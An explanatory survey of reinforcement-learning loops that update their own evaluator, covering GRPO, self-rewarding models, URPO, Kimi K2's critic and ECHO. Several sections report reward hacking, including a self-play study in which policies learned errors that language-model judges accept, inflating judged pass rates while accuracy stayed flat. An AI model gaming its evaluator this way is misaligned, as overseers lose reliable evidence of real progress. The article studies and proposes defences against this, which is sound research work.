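# Training loops that update their own evaluator: what changes, what drifts and what holds it in place

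## The parts of a training loop that can change

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In mathematics and programming, the evaluator can be a short program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. Essays, research reports and role-play can't be checked this way, so developers usually have a second language model score them, often against a written list of criteria. Most developers choose the evaluator and any criteria before training starts and keep them fixed until it ends.

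Some training systems, most of them from 2025 and 2026, also change the evaluator while the model trains, and use the model's own recent answers to decide how. They are one branch of the work on self-evolving agents, which Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) review in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*. Changing the evaluator is meant to help it keep up with the model, but it means that the score used to judge whether the model has improved comes from an evaluator that is also changing. Much of the evidence about these systems comes from preprints whose results no other group has reproduced.

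### One round of training

The model being trained is usually called the policy, meaning a rule for producing answers or actions. A round begins with the policy answering the same question several times. Each answer, or sequence of actions if the task involves tools, is a rollout. Rollouts are on-policy if they come from the current version of the policy, and off-policy if they come from an older version or another source. The evaluator gives each rollout a number, the reward. An evaluator can be a program, a model trained to predict human preferences, or a language model that gives verdicts, usually called a judge. In the next step, credit assignment, the algorithm divides positive or negative credit for the outcome among the steps or tokens that led to it. The update then makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely.

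Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model. The older method, PPO, needs an extra network to predict how well the policy should do on a question. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same question (64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments). The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

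advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take four rollouts with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. The update pushes hard toward the first rollout, mildly toward the second, and away from the other two. (These figures divide the summed squares by four. Code that divides by three gives 1.22, 0.41, −0.82 and −0.82, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

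In the basic version, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives. If only the finished answer earns a reward, a filler sentence gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer version, in which a model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after that token.

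The advantages depend only on the relative sizes of the differences between rewards. Adding 0.05 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, so an evaluator that becomes uniformly more generous raises the reward curve without teaching the policy anything more. Shrinking the differences tenfold, so that the rewards become 0.63, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.58, again gives advantages of 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving larger advantages to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

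When all four rewards are equal, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and standard implementations set every advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The policy then learns nothing from the rewards, whether the four answers are all excellent or all bad. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that if training includes a separate penalty for straying from a reference model, that penalty is the only training signal left.

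### What can change besides the policy

The most obvious part that can change is the judge's weights. Developers can retrain a separate judge between rounds. ECHO, for example, trains a critic alongside the policy, and the critic writes its diagnoses in words. Developers can also let one model both answer and judge, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls self-rewarding. Every update to such a model changes both the policy and the judge.

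The criteria can change while the judge stays the same. The evaluator scores answers against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and a loop can revise that text directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places DR Tulu, an agent for long research tasks, in this group. Other loops train a rubric generator, a model that writes the rubric for a given question. EvoLM does this and keeps the judge that applies the rubrics frozen.

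A training loop can change how it turns a rubric into a reward. Suppose one criterion is that a report gives a source for every figure. The evaluator could award a mark from 0 to 10, tick a box on a checklist, or deduct a point for each figure without a source. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose system EvoRS revises such choices during training, applied several of these scoring mechanisms to the same on-policy responses and obtained clearly different distributions of scores. They report that continuous marks tend to bunch near the top, checklists give a sparse signal, and deductions can punish too much. The scores then have to be combined. With a weighted average, good style can make up for a factual error, unless a gate sets the reward to zero after any serious error.

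A trained model can perform credit assignment. ARCO trains the policy together with an evaluator that scores individual steps, and constrains those scores to add up to the final outcome of the task.

Supervision routing determines which training signal an example receives, or which component it trains. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, RACE. When a question's rollouts differ but their rewards do not, RACE uses the question to train the rubric generator instead of the policy. The thresholds for this sorting also change during training.

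Finally, the loop needs a way to accept or reject each proposed change to the evaluator. Li and colleagues score the same recorded rollouts with the current reward system and several candidates, and keep the current one if no candidate does better. A loop could also revise the process by which it changes itself. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this meta co-evolution and finds very little of it so far. Its example is the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators develop together.

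A retained update is a change to a component that the loop keeps and uses in later rounds. A rubric generator with frozen weights writes different rubrics for a question about kidney disease and a question about contract law, and the same paragraph would score differently under each, but this is not a retained update because no component has changed. If the same question and answer are submitted to the evaluator at the start of training and again much later, a difference beyond the evaluator's normal random variation means that the loop has retained an update somewhere. In EvoRS, the criteria can differ from question to question, but the reward system that produces them changes only at revisions, which can come every five training steps. Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents in general when they require a persistent effect on the policy and exclude the temporary effect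 of an instruction.

The narrower term co-evolution refers to training in which the policy and evaluator both receive updates and each affects the other's next update. If developers retrain a judge every month on unrelated human labels, the judge changes but does not co-evolve with the policy.

### Why anyone updates an evaluator

A fixed evaluator can stop distinguishing between responses as training progresses. For example, a rubric for an essay question might have five items. Early in training, one rollout meets two items and another meets four, so GRPO can learn from the difference in their scores. Several hundred updates later, nearly every rollout meets all five. The essays may still differ a good deal in quality, but not in ways the rubric measures, so they all get full marks and the question stops contributing to training. Li and colleagues show an early stage of this with a fixed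 scorer, whose scores fall in a narrower range for later responses.

Chen and colleagues measured how often all rollouts for a question tied, meaning they received exactly the same reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, alternating between the policy and the rubric generator in phases of fixed length, and tested five checkpoints on the same 100 questions. The share of tied questions was between 27% and 32% up to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. This is one run, and it is not evidence about a fixed evaluator, since the rubric generator was learning too. It suggests that ties are common and that updating the rubrics on a timetable does not reliably remove them. The rewards alone do not show how many ties came from weak rubrics and how many from a policy that had started to give the same answer every time.

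The problem probably starts before the scores tie. If a judge's scores for four good answers differ by a hundredth or two only because of noise, GRPO scales those differences up into advantages of the usual size, and the policy learns from the noise.

The other reason to update the evaluator is that the policy moves to answers on which the evaluator was never reliable. A reward model learns from some collection of answers, and there is little reason to trust it on very different ones. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, which can include answers that were rare or absent in the evaluator's training data. The result is often reward hacking, where the policy gains a high score without the quality that the score was meant to measure, for example by padding an answer or agreeing with the user. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which training must shift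 the policy toward outputs that raise the measured reward while the true objective gets worse. The looser definition also covers cases where the score rises but quality stays the same.

Concern about outdated evaluators dates back at least to *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO. It suggests that an old reward model might not be good enough to supervise the current policy, and tests an iterative version of GRPO. This version generates new training data for the reward model from the policy's latest samples, continues the reward model's training with 10% of historical data mixed in, and then trains the policy further against the updated reward model.

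Ties show up directly in the rewards, so a loop can detect them from its own records. Reward hacking is harder to detect because those records can look healthy, with well-spread scores and a rising average. Finding it requires some judgment of quality from a source other than those records.

### What a rising score no longer shows

Suppose the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70 over a hundred steps. If the evaluator stayed fixed, the policy now produces answers that it scores higher, though they may not actually be better. If the evaluator changed during those steps, the reward may have risen only because the new evaluator is more lenient. A stricter rubric can also lower the average while the answers improve.

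In a small example, *HarnessRL* (2026) attributes a fall in group reward to a changed rubric. Because the rubric and the policy both affect that reward, its system holds the policy fixed and compares the current and candidate rubrics on one recorded group of rollouts. This comparison shows how much the change of rubric alters the scores, but not which rubric is the better measure. Going back to the original evaluator does not settle that either, because the policy's new answers are the ones it was suspected of misjudging.

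Evaluator drift is a change over training in the score an evaluator gives to the same answer, or in how well its scores track real quality. Even a frozen evaluator can drift in the second sense, because its scores may track quality well on the policy's early answers and badly on its later ones.

Developers usually base some of the judging on an external anchor, a source of judgment that the loop does not update, such as human labels, executable tests or a frozen model. Wang and colleagues warn that without one, a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. They cite URPO, a method that combines policy training and reward modelling in a single step. In URPO, self-generated rewards alone often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and human preference data remained necessary. An anchor is not necessarily correct, since human labels can be careless and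 tests incomplete. It also does not stop other parts of the evaluation from changing. EvoLM's judge is frozen, but its scores can still shift because the rubrics it reads come from a generator that keeps learning.

Published systems illustrate each of the components:

| Component | Case | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's weights, shared with the policy | Self-rewarding models | One model answers and judges, so each update alters both |
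| Judge's weights, in a separate model | ECHO | A critic trains alongside the policy |
| Text of the criteria | DR Tulu | New criteria come from the policy's latest answers |
| Rubric generator | EvoLM | The generator trains; the judge that applies its rubrics does not |
| Scoring mechanism and combination of scores | EvoRS | An agent proposes revisions to the whole reward system |
| Credit assignment | ARCO | A step scorer trains together with the policy |
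| Supervision routing | RACE | Each group of rollouts trains the policy, goes to the rubric generator, or drops out |
| Acceptance rule | Red Queen Gödel Machine | A new evaluator takes over only after a test on fixed labels |

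## A model trained on its own verdicts: self-rewarding and self-play

Self-rewarding loops use one model as both policy and evaluator, which is the simplest way to make the evaluator change with the policy. Every update then changes the evaluator, even if no step trains its judging directly.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built an early version of this loop on Llama 2 70B. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote those judgements, and the researchers kept only the ones that ranked answers as human annotators had. The trained model then wrote four answers to each new question and scored each answer out of 5 three times, and the scores were averaged to reduce noise. The researchers paired the best-scoring and worst-scoring answers to each question and trained the model on these pairs with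 direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The updated model then wrote and judged the next round of answers.

Two rounds of this improved the answers. With GPT-4 as the outside judge, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo on 9.9% of questions before the loop and 20.4% after it. The model also became slightly better at judging, as its agreement with human rankings on examples kept out of training rose from 78.7% to 80.4% after the first round and 81.7% after the second. But training on the judging examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop, so most of the improvement in judging came from human rankings, and the loop added only three points.

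The average answer also more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues note that judges tend to rate long answers higher, and they leave open whether reward hacking can happen in their loop. The gains did not extend to mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address that weakness by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

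*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added training for the judging itself. The model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer, and the judgement it prefers becomes training data. Four rounds raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%. The judge also drifted towards higher scores. Its average score for answers from the original, untrained model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds. The comparison step seems to have caused this, since it favoured the more generous of two judgements 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Over the same two rounds, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on a fixed set of 170 pairs rose only from 51% to 55%. The last two rounds trained only the answering.

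*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training when the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. Training on this reward makes likely answers likelier. The guarantees don't cover training loops in which the model reads an answer and writes a verdict.

### Player and referee in one model

Yuan and colleagues gave their model labelled judging examples only at the start, whereas *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps labelled judgements in the training mix throughout. Each batch contains mathematics and coding problems with known answers, lists of answers that people or AI models have already ranked, and open-ended instructions with no labels.

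For the problems with known answers, a rule supplies the reward. For the ranked lists, the model acts as referee and scores every answer on the list. Its reward is Kendall's tau, which measures how well its ranking agrees with the labelled one:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four answers make six pairs, so a referee that orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly gets (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. For an open-ended instruction, the model writes eight answers and scores them all in a single prompt, and GRPO uses those scores directly as rewards. A referee that raises all eight scores by the same amount does no harm, but one that ranks the answers differently changes what the policy learns.

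The first 100 training steps leave out the open-ended instructions, so the model gets some training as a referee on labelled data before its own scores are used to train it.

Lu and colleagues compared URPO with ordinary GRPO, in which a separate, frozen reward model scored the open-ended answers. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, against 42.24 for GRPO, and averaged 35.66 on mathematics benchmarks, against 32.66. On Qwen3-8B, URPO also scored higher on AlpacaEval (39.25 against 36.77), but the mathematics averages were about the same (39.57 for URPO and 39.75 for GRPO). Training collapsed on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers switched to a version that had already received extra training on reasoning.

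They also report that URPO produces a better judge than the reward model it replaces, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The URPO model with that score was trained on ranked answers and reasoning problems but no open-ended instructions, so it had never trained on its own scores. The comparison supports the claim that practice at mathematics and coding helps a judge that also learns from labelled rankings. The ablation has no RewardBench score for the full mix of all three kinds of data. A model trained on ranked answers and self-scored instructions, without the reasoning problems, reached 84.70, so it was no worse a judge than the separate reward model despite training on its own scores.

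When Lu and colleagues removed the ranked answers and kept the self-scored, open-ended instructions, the RewardBench score fell to 62.39, about five points above the untrained model. So most of the evaluator's reliability seems to come from the labels on the ranked answers. The open-ended instructions do improve the model's answers, with an AlpacaEval score of 31.43 without them and 44.84 with them. Some of that gain may come from practice at open-ended writing, whatever the quality of the scores.

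### Self-play with a hidden answer key

Nobody can check URPO's self-assigned scores against an answer key, because open-ended instructions don't have one. A July 2026 preprint tested self-judging on problems that do have an answer key, but the training loop didn't use the key. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and the main experiment used Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. The preprint's author calls the loop self-play because the policy's only opponent is a judge made from the same model.

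In each iteration, the policy generated four answers to each of 128 training questions. The judge received the question, the final answer and a trace of the working, and scored the answer's correctness between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. Each DPO pair consisted of a passing answer and a failing answer to the same question. Separately, a program compared the policy's final answers on 1,319 test questions with the answer key. The key never appeared in a prompt, and the results of this check were never used in training.

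Between the first and second iterations, the judge's pass rate on the test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. A developer who could see only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model was answering almost every question correctly, when about four answers in five were still wrong.

A control run used the same training method but rewarded exact match to the key. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the inflation was specific to training against the judge. Since even a perfect reward improved accuracy very little in the same number of steps, the judge can't explain all of the flat accuracy in the main run, but it did cause the false appearance of progress.

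### How large the gap can get

The distance between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy follows from two kinds of error. Let *a* be the accuracy, *f* the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and *n* the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). The judge passes the right answers that it doesn't reject, plus the wrong answers that it accepts:

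pass rate = *a* × (1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

gap = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *n*

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer (*f* = 1 and *n* = 0), so it cannot exceed 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong.

The formula multiplies rates, so it works exactly for a single run but only roughly for averages over several. The preprint repeats the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, and gives results run by run. In one of these runs, the rates for 256 test questions after training correspond to 60 right answers, 196 wrong ones and 221 passes. The highest false-positive rate in any of the Gemma runs was 0.82, which fits these numbers only if the judge passed all 60 right answers and 161 of the wrong ones. That makes *a* 0.234, *f* 0.821 and *n* zero:

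gap = 0.766 × 0.821 − 0.234 × 0 = 0.629

The ceiling for this run was 0.766. The gap was already 0.414 before training, so the judge was badly wrong from the start, and self-play made it worse. Only three of the five Gemma runs inflated, although the runs differed just in their random seed.

The ceiling also means that the gap must be small when the policy is accurate. If the policy answers 93% of questions correctly, the gap is at most 0.07, however bad the judge is. Qwen3-4B reaches roughly that accuracy on these problems when it can reason at length, but the experiment switched that reasoning off and asked for a short structured reply, which kept accuracy near 20%. The headline gap was therefore measured on a policy working well below its ability, on problems that are easy for it when it can reason at length.

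The preprint has some evidence from a more natural case, where a model reasons freely about programming problems it finds hard, but only from before any self-play. Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning on, wrote programs for 120 recent coding problems, and about 70% of the valid programs were wrong. When the model judged its own work, it accepted 44.5% of the wrong programs. So the starting weakness doesn't depend on the artificial format, but we can't tell from these figures how much training would enlarge it.

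### Did the judge change, or only the answers?

The pass rate may have risen either because the judge became more lenient, as it did in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, or because the policy moved towards wrong answers that the judge would have accepted all along.

The loop has no step that trains judging. It updates the policy through LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. If the judge runs with the same adapters, its verdicts could shift as the policy trains, so the self-judge's pass rate alone can't show whether the policy improved. Judges outside the loop are more useful for this because they stayed frozen.

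The author gave the policy's answers from both iterations to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B without retraining either. Llama's false-positive rate rose from 0.48 to 0.57, and Gemma's from 0.76 to 0.92. Since neither judge had changed, the increases must come from the answers. Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of the policy, accepted 77% of the errors. In another test, the Qwen policy trained against a Llama judge, which updates to Qwen can't alter, and the final gap was still 0.40.

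The effect also appears without training. Choosing the program the judge rated highest from a larger pool is enough to widen the gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of programs that pass the hidden unit tests. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of the 120 coding problems. With one program to choose from, the judge's pass rate was 0.20 above the share that passed the tests. With 16, it was 0.59 above, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

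This is mainly evidence of a policy exploiting a fixed weakness. It counts as evaluator drift in the sense that the scores track quality less and less well. Unlike this evidence, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* measures changes in a judge's verdict on the same answer.

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) studies a loop that updates its own judge, using a toy model small enough to enumerate completely. Real quality stopped improving after the first iteration, the judge's alignment decayed, and the policy lost most of its variety, while the internal score kept rising. The changes that helped most slowed the judge's updates or corrected the judge from outside. The result comes from a blog post about a toy model, but it suggests that updating a judge doesn't by itself fix the weakness seen in frozen judges.

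### Three judges share the blind spot

One defence is to ask several judges and accept an answer only if all of them do. The author tried this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Together they still accepted 65% of the wrong test answers on average, and 55% in their best run. Llama alone accepted 57% in that run, so the other two judges added almost nothing. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, about 47% of the wrong answers would have got past all three.

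The results were worse when the unanimous verdict became the training reward. The share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. The policy had apparently learned to produce errors that language models in general accept.

This makes agreement between judges weak evidence that an answer is correct, at least after a policy has trained against similar judges. For code, agreement can be weak evidence even before such training. Three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate that independent mistakes would produce. Two of the three were Qwen models, so some overlap is to be expected.

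### Making the judge answer first

The author attributes this to the judge scoring a finished answer on how plausible it is. A wrong answer with tidy working can score well without the judge doing the problem. Telling the judge to do the problem isn't enough. Its ordinary instructions already asked it to solve the problem independently. When a stronger version told it to recompute the answer and reject anything uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in an audit of 128 questions.

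Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's cut the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012. The judge could see the policy's answer throughout, but it could accept that answer only if its own matched. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished its own gave nearly the same result on the full test set, with a false-positive rate of about 0.01 and 97% of right answers accepted. For a Llama judge, having to commit to an answer first lowered the false-positive rate to 0.035.

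When the judge solves the problem correctly, a wrong answer from the policy can't match the judge's answer. A false positive requires the judge to make the same mistake as the policy, so the false positive rate should stay below the judge's error rate, about 7% here. This assumes that the judge reaches its answer independently. If seeing the policy's answer pulls the judge towards it, or if both models tend to make the same mistakes, the protection is weaker.

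The author then used the answer-hidden judge as the reward in the self-play loop. Across three runs and both iterations, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The loop no longer showed false gains, but accuracy stayed almost flat, as it nearly had when the answer key was the reward.

Some of the improvement may come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved the problem first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had only 256. The main Qwen comparison is less open to this explanation, because the author says the two versions differ only in whether the judge commits to an answer first.

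The judge also has to be able to solve the problem. On the coding task, with 16 programs to choose from, committing first reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.378 to 0.227. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. This is a particular problem for self-rewarding, because a model that fills both roles and can reason in both will solve about as many problems as judge as it does as policy. The gap can then be largest on hard problems, where the judge's own answer is least reliable. In the GSM8K experiment, the judge could solve problems that the policy, with its reasoning switched off, mostly could not, an advantage a self-rewarding loop wouldn't normally have.

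Essays and advice have no single answer to commit to, so the method doesn't carry over directly. The nearest tested equivalent is to give the judge a good answer from elsewhere for comparison. In *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026), models that judged their own answers using a reference improved more than models that judged without one, and did better than models trained only to imitate the references. The references came from stronger models or from people, so the judging again depended partly on a source outside the loop.

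## A separate critic retrained alongside the policy: Kimi K2 and ECHO

Developers updated evaluators during training before language models took over the judging. Zong and colleagues trace the practice of training reward models on new comparisons between pairs of behaviours to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a problem with fixed reward models called over-optimization, in which true quality tends to rise for a while and then often falls, even though the reward model's own scores keep improving. Retraining the reward model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this in simulations, with a "gold-standard" reward model standing in for people. Over-optimization shrank with each iteration, but the improvement began to level off after three. The most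 robust variant restarted the policy from the base model each time, which left it less room to optimize.

Kimi K2 and ECHO both retrain a critic during reinforcement learning without collecting new human comparisons, which are expensive. K2's critic learns from tasks with checkable answers, and ECHO's learns from whether its advice improves the policy's next attempt.

### Kimi K2's critic

Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Its reinforcement learning mixes tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, with open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where a critic supplies the reward.

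The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the critic's training in two stages. Before reinforcement learning, training on a mix of public and in-house preference data teaches the model to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each open-ended prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. General rubrics cover clarity, conversational engagement and an objective tone. Others are meant to prevent reward hacking by forbidding an answer to open with a compliment to the user or explain why it is a good answer. Moonshot AI's data team also writes rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

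Some of these criteria can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the rest against its own judgement. An update to the critic can change how much weight it gives each criterion, so the standard can change even if nobody edits a rubric.

Meanwhile, the policy also produces rollouts for the checkable tasks, and Moonshot AI uses them to keep updating the critic. The report doesn't describe the training format. One natural version would show the critic two solutions to the same equation, only one of which matches the known answer, and train it to prefer that one. Because the rollouts come from the current policy, the critic is trained on the mistakes the policy makes now. The aim is to make the critic a better judge of essays and advice too, where there is no answer to check.

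It is also unclear whether the critic and the policy are separate models. The report refers to updates to "the critic model", but it also describes K2 as evaluating its own outputs, and Kimi's announcement describes the model as its own critic. The two roles may share weights, as in self-rewarding, or the critic may be a copy of the policy that is updated separately. Either way, the critic has its own training signal, which the original self-rewarding loop lacked once its rounds began.

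### Does being right carry over to taste?

Some of what a critic learns from checkable tasks probably transfers to subjective ones. A critic that has learned to detect false steps in a proof may also detect contradictions in an essay. But checkable tasks contain no information about whether a joke is funny or a letter of condolence has the right tone, so a critic could get much better at mathematics without getting better at judging these.

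The habits that carry over could also be the wrong ones. A good solution to a mathematics problem usually commits to one right answer, but good advice about whether to change careers may need to present two options and admit uncertainty. Moonshot AI acknowledges that K2's evaluation may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, and attributes this to rubrics that penalize hedging and reward a single clear recommendation. More training on problems with one right answer seems unlikely to correct that bias, and might strengthen it.

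A direct test would train two critics, one with the checkable rollouts and one without, and compare both with human rankings of open-ended answers. The published results for open-ended tasks are all for the finished model. On July 17, 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open-source models on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. It also won 85.0% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, where a language model is the judge. These results show that people and a model judge liked the answers the whole recipe produced, but not how much the critic or the updates to it contributed.

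The closest evidence is from URPO, in which one model both answers and judges. Replacing its checkable reasoning problems with instructions whose answers the model scored itself barely lowered its RewardBench score, but removing the preference data, a set of ranked answers, lowered it much more. The comparison with K2 is inexact because URPO used the reasoning problems to practise answering, while K2 uses them to train the critic. Still, the result suggests that the preference data K2's critic started with may matter more than the later updates.

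Moonshot AI kept the general approach for K2's successor, K2.5. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) presents its "generative reward models", language models that grade answers in some detail, as an extension of K2's self-critique. They now assess coding and search agents as well as chat, and they supplement rule-based rewards where an outcome can be checked. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics with them to make reward hacking harder. The report's description of these rewards does not mention updating the critic on checkable rollouts, so it is unclear whether K2.5 still does this.

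### ECHO's critic

ECHO trains its critic to give advice. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the system, argues that a fixed critic becomes outdated because the policy's mistakes change. Early in training, an agent may not know how to use a website, and a general hint will help. Later, it may fail only because it overlooked one of a customer's requirements.

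In each round, the policy attempts a task and a fixed scorer outside the loop grades the attempt. The critic, which by default starts from the same base model as the policy, reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The policy then retries the task eight times, each time with a different critique added to the task description. The scorer grades the new attempts, and GRPO updates both models. The policy's advantages come from comparing the eight new scores, and the critic's come from comparing how much the score improved after each critique.

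In ECHO, the critic can change which attempts the policy makes and learns from, but it never sets the policy's reward. If the critic becomes too generous or too harsh, the scores don't shift with it, so ECHO is much less exposed to false progress than a loop where the critic does the scoring.

Li and colleagues wanted the critic to get more credit for small improvements to attempts that were already good. With scores from 0 to 1 and the setting used in the experiments, its reward is:

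critic reward = ln((1.1 − score before) / (1.1 − score after))

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 gets a reward of 0.05, and one from 0.90 to 0.95 gets 0.29. But that difference disappears when GRPO turns the rewards into advantages. All eight critiques in a group are about the same first attempt, so they share a starting score, and GRPO's calculation cancels anything that shifts or rescales a whole group's rewards.

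The logarithm does change the advantages within a group. If the second attempts in a group of four score 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, plain differences in score would give the critic advantages of −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. With the logarithm they are −1.03, −0.74, 0.25 and 1.53, so the critique that led to the perfect attempt gets more credit and the one that led to the 0.8 attempt gets less. The logarithm has no effect when a task is scored only as success or failure.

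Because credit is relative, a critique that lowers the score can still get a positive advantage if most of the others lower it more.

Replacing the logarithm with plain differences lowered scores for the smaller of two tested models by 3.3 points in an online-shopping environment and 4.3 in a science simulator. The larger model's scores fell by 3.2 and 2.0 points. Only the larger model had a bigger drop in the shopping environment, although Li and colleagues say the effect is larger there because agents get closer to full marks.

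### What happened when the critic was frozen

The main experiments used four environments: WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), SciWorld (simulated science experiments) and DeepSearch (answering questions by searching). Li and colleagues compared ECHO with ordinary GRPO and with a version of ECHO whose critic they did not update.

| Model and method | SciWorld | WebShop | DeepSearch | ALFWorld | Average |
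|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with no critic | 79.14 | 82.37 | 33.25 | 87.50 | 70.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | 68.58 | 83.60 | 40.25 | 85.75 | 69.55 |
| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 82.88 | 90.03 | 47.25 | 91.25 | 77.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO with no critic | 81.24 | 83.55 | 42.25 | 89.50 | 74.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | 72.19 | 84.99 | 42.50 | 92.50 | 73.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 85.63 | 89.97 | 46.75 | 93.75 | 79.03 |

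Updating the critic raised the average score by 8.3 points for the 4B model and 6.0 for the 7B model. (The paper gives 9.25 for the 4B model, which doesn't match its own scores.) On average, a frozen critic was about a point worse than no critic. Nearly all of that deficit comes from SciWorld, where the frozen critic lowered scores by 10.6 and 9.1 points, while in the other environments it usually helped. These are single figures without error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise, but ECHO came first in all eight comparisons.

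Li and colleagues read this as evidence that a frozen critic goes stale. But their frozen critic appears to be the base model, which had never been trained to give useful advice, so it may have fallen behind the policy or it may have been a poor adviser from the start. Training a critic for half the run and then freezing it would separate these explanations. The WebShop training curves give some support for staleness, since the frozen critic did well early and fell behind later.

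ECHO also checked that the policy's mistakes change during training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short diagnosis of each failed attempt by the 4B model from early, middle and late in training, and a map of these diagnoses by similarity showed the most common types of failure shifting. The phases overlapped more in ALFWorld and SciWorld. Freezing the critic hurt performance most in SciWorld, which fits slightly less well with the idea that changing mistakes explain the drop.

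The critic's advice also became more specific. On WebShop, the share of critiques that Gemini classed as coarse fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that pointed to a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. The prompt asks for brief, high-level suggestions, so training seems to have made the critic follow its written instructions somewhat less closely.

Li and colleagues tested whether the critiques helped by comparing second attempts made with and without them. On WebShop, second attempts early in training gained 6.54 points with a critique and 0.81 without. Late in training, they gained 7.54 and 0.23. The critiques clearly helped, and their benefit grew during training. Some of that growth must come from the policy, which was also learning to use critiques. Gemini classified 75% of second attempts early in training, and 95% late in training, as fixing the problem identified in the critique.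 Pairing a late critic with an early policy would show how much the critiques themselves had improved.

### Two ways for a critic to go wrong

The same two training targets appear in two other systems that Zong and colleagues describe. RL Tango trains a verifier on whether the outcome is correct, and WaltzRL rewards a critique model only when its suggestions improve its partner's next response.

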